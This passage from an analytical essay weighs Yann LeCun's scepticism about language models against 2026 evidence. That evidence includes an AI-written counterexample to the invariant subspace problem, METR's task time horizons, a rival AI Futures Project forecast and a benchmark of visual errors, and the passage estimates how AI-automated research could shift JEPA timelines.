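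LeCun told Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". At ECCV he said that a network does no reasoning while producing a single token, and that models make up for this by writing out many more tokens than the answer needs. Both descriptions are reasonable, but if every improvement turns a language model into something else, no result could show that language models reach human level. His 2025 claim at Davos that language models would soon stop being the central component of AI systems is easier to test. A model that also takes images, learns from rewards and writes out its reasoning would not confirm that claim, because it still has a language model at its centre.

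### Proofs, long tasks and a rival forecast

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional space of a standard kind maps some smaller closed part of that space into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the answer is no, and the paper proves this with a counterexample. A formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

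In November OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026).

In March 2024 LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that language models "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan". The proofs refute the claim about reasoning, at least for mathematics.

The best evidence on planning comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, has reached as much as 27 hours for public models, and is doubling about every 3.6 months.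 Most of the tasks involve software, and the newest have answers that a program can check.

These results bear directly on LeCun's argument that errors compound. In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues, with LeCun as a co-author, still wrote that the errors of language models "diverge exponentially with prediction length", which makes long interactions brittle. Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. With a one-hour horizon, its chance of finishing a 27-hour task is

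$$0.5^{27}\approx\frac{1}{134\text{ million}}.$$

A model with a 27-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task, which requires the hourly failure rate to have fallen from 50% to about 2.5%. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough. But it shows that the argument leaves out how the error rate can fall fast enough for long tasks to become possible, even though errors compound.

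LeCun also said at Brown that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions. If he is right, 27 hours of software work must require less prediction than one would expect. That is plausible, because a programmer can run a change, see what breaks and undo it, whereas a robot that drops a plate can't undo the damage. The METR results may therefore be weak evidence about physical work, even if LeCun is wrong about planning on a computer.

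The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress than LeCun does. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), its authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In April, LeCun's best case was only a "good path" within five years. The two views are hard to reconcile unless "virtually all tasks" excludes most physical work.

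The group's forecast is also conditional, since it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. It has changed quickly, too. Before the update, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. The main evidence for the change is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one laboratory, which could be wrong. LeCun looks stubborn in comparison because he refuses to revise his view with each new result, but forecasters who do revise theirs may have to reverse themselves if progress slows.

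### Driving, dishes and pictures

The evidence for LeCun's view comes mainly from the physical world. In Seoul in October, he pointed out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old does around the house without training, and that no car drives itself everywhere, "a task that any teenager can learn in a few hours of practice" (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

At ECCV he added that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours and rarely crashes while learning. Companies, he said, have billions of hours of recordings from cars, along with the commands of expert drivers, but still haven't built a car that can drive anywhere. The cars that come closest depend on hand-designed components. He also described a house cat that gets on top of a tall cupboard by bouncing off the wall and the furniture. Engineers can now build a robot strong and agile enough to do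 this, but not one that would work out the route.

The comparison with the teenager is a little unfair, because a 17-year-old has already been awake for roughly 90,000 hours. The 20 hours of practice build on what the teenager already understands about roads, weather and other people. LeCun would agree, since he thinks watching the world makes the quick learning possible. But the example shows only that earlier experience is valuable, not which kind of network would make the best use of it.

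*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) reports a related weakness in models that read images. The researchers collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from questions that some model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

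The drop from about 97% to 86% fits what LeCun told Manyika: developers train models on common questions, but there are infinitely many others, and a system that seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid" when given a version of a question it wasn't trained on. The visual errors also fit his view that text is the easy part. But 86% is a high score on a test built around known failures, and it makes a permanent limit less likely than his wording suggests.

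None of this shows that a JEPA would do better. V-JEPA 2 was only slightly better than guessing on the harder physics test, and in the cup task a robot model that takes instructions in words did about as well as the hierarchical JEPA planner. Cadot reports that LeCun and Balestriero's October study found that a small model with good data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. That would be a reason to prefer their method because it costs less, but a larger, less efficient model could still reach the same abilities first if enough people pay for it.

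### Whether the target has narrowed

LeCun acknowledged some of this progress in Seoul. According to 박, he complained that current AI replays what people already know, but made exceptions for mathematics and software development. The Korea Herald's *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (2026) also reports him saying that AI can prove theorems while robots struggle with household chores.

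In Nam's paraphrase, LeCun said that language models excel at predictable sequences, such as code and mathematics, and that most of the real world is less predictable. This doesn't explain the new proofs very well, because nobody could have predicted the next line of an argument that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. LeCun gave Manyika a different reason for the models' success in these two subjects, that a program can check the answer, and it fits the proofs much better.

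The exception should stay roughly limited to the tasks it covers now if predictability is the reason for it, but if checking is the reason, it should spread to any task where a computer can easily score attempts. That could include some robot tasks, because a computer can check from a camera image whether a table is clear, and a simulated robot can make a million attempts without damaging anything. But simulators get contact and friction slightly wrong, so a skill learned in one may fail in a real kitchen.

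LeCun's target is much the same as before, since his definition of human-level AI has always included physical skill. He gave Fridman the same examples in 2024, including the 20 hours of driving and the dishwasher, and contrasted them with language models that pass the bar exam. But his list of things language models can't do has become shorter. In 2024 it consisted of understanding the physical world, remembering, reasoning and planning. By late 2026 he could still defend including understanding the physical world, but reasoning and planning belonged on the list only outside mathematics and software.

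At ECCV, LeCun proposed judging intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn, much as Goldfeder and colleagues had. He added that someone who has trained for a task beforehand is only following a recipe. By that standard, the proofs should count as intelligence, because an open problem has no recipe. A defender of LeCun could fairly reply that the range of tasks is still narrow, but it includes much of AI researchers' daily work.

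The February paper is also less categorical than LeCun's keynote seven months later, in which he told the audience to give up generative models. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the idea of one architecture "to rule them all" and say that their goal doesn't dictate any particular one. They name JEPA as a promising example, alongside Dreamer 4 and Genie 2, two Google DeepMind systems that can generate video.

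Under his definition, an AI that ran a research laboratory but couldn't clear a table would not be human-level. His dates for human-level AI could therefore be technically correct even if most of the economic and scientific effects that people associate with it had already occurred, an outcome he didn't expect.

### How automated research could change the JEPA dates

JEPA research consists largely of mathematics and software, the two subjects LeCun exempts. LeWorldModel takes only hours to train, a program can count how often the model reaches its goals, and a proof checker can verify theorems such as the one about LeJEPA. An AI agent could invent a new penalty against collapse and get a score for it the same day, and a laboratory could run thousands of such agents.

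Robot experiments are harder to speed up. If the agents produce 100 promising variants, and each needs 100 five-minute trials on a real arm, testing them takes 833 hours, or about five weeks of continuous work for one robot. A company can buy more robots, but someone still has to reset the table between trials.

The effect on the dates depends on how much of the work AI can accelerate. If it speeds up a fraction $f$ of the work by a factor $s$, research that would have taken $T$ years takes

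$$T\left(1-f+\frac{f}{s}\right).$$

In December 2025, LeCun forecast five to ten years in the optimistic case and 20 years or more in the slow case. Suppose AI starts to speed up part of the research tenfold in December 2027, around the time the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best researchers. The fractions in the table are invented.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up tenfold | Optimistic branch | Slow branch begins |
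|---|---|---|
| none | late 2030 to late 2035 | late 2045 |
| 30% | early 2030 to late 2033 | early 2041 |
| 70% | early 2029 to late 2030 | mid-2034 |
| 90% | mid-2028 to mid-2029 | mid-2031 |

The slow branch changes most. If AI can accelerate 70% of the work, an obstacle that would have delayed success until 2045 delays it only until 2034, within LeCun's original optimistic window. Even if AI finished that 70% instantly, success would still not come until 2033, because the remaining 30% would take more than five years. LeCun's 20-year estimate therefore makes sense only if AI won't do much of the research, or if most of the remaining work is work AI can't accelerate.

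There is some reason to believe the second possibility, because agents can improve a score but the later milestones don't have one. Nobody has written a test for a configurator, so an automated researcher would first have to define success. In a paper mentioned by 凤凰网, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't replace human genius because they don't make creative leaps. He thinks AI needs to run simulations in virtual environments to gain some physical intuition before it derives a formula. The invariant subspace counterexample weakens his general claim about creative leaps, but mathematicians had stated that problem precisely long before Claude solved it. Nobody has stated the configurator problem that precisely.

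Automated researchers might also not choose JEPAs. They could test JEPAs, video generators, extended language models and methods that nobody has proposed yet, and keep whichever worked. LeCun has been telling people to stop working on language models. If the method that worked were a JEPA, he would have been right that human-level AI needed a new method, but the date it arrived would have depended on the language models that did the research.
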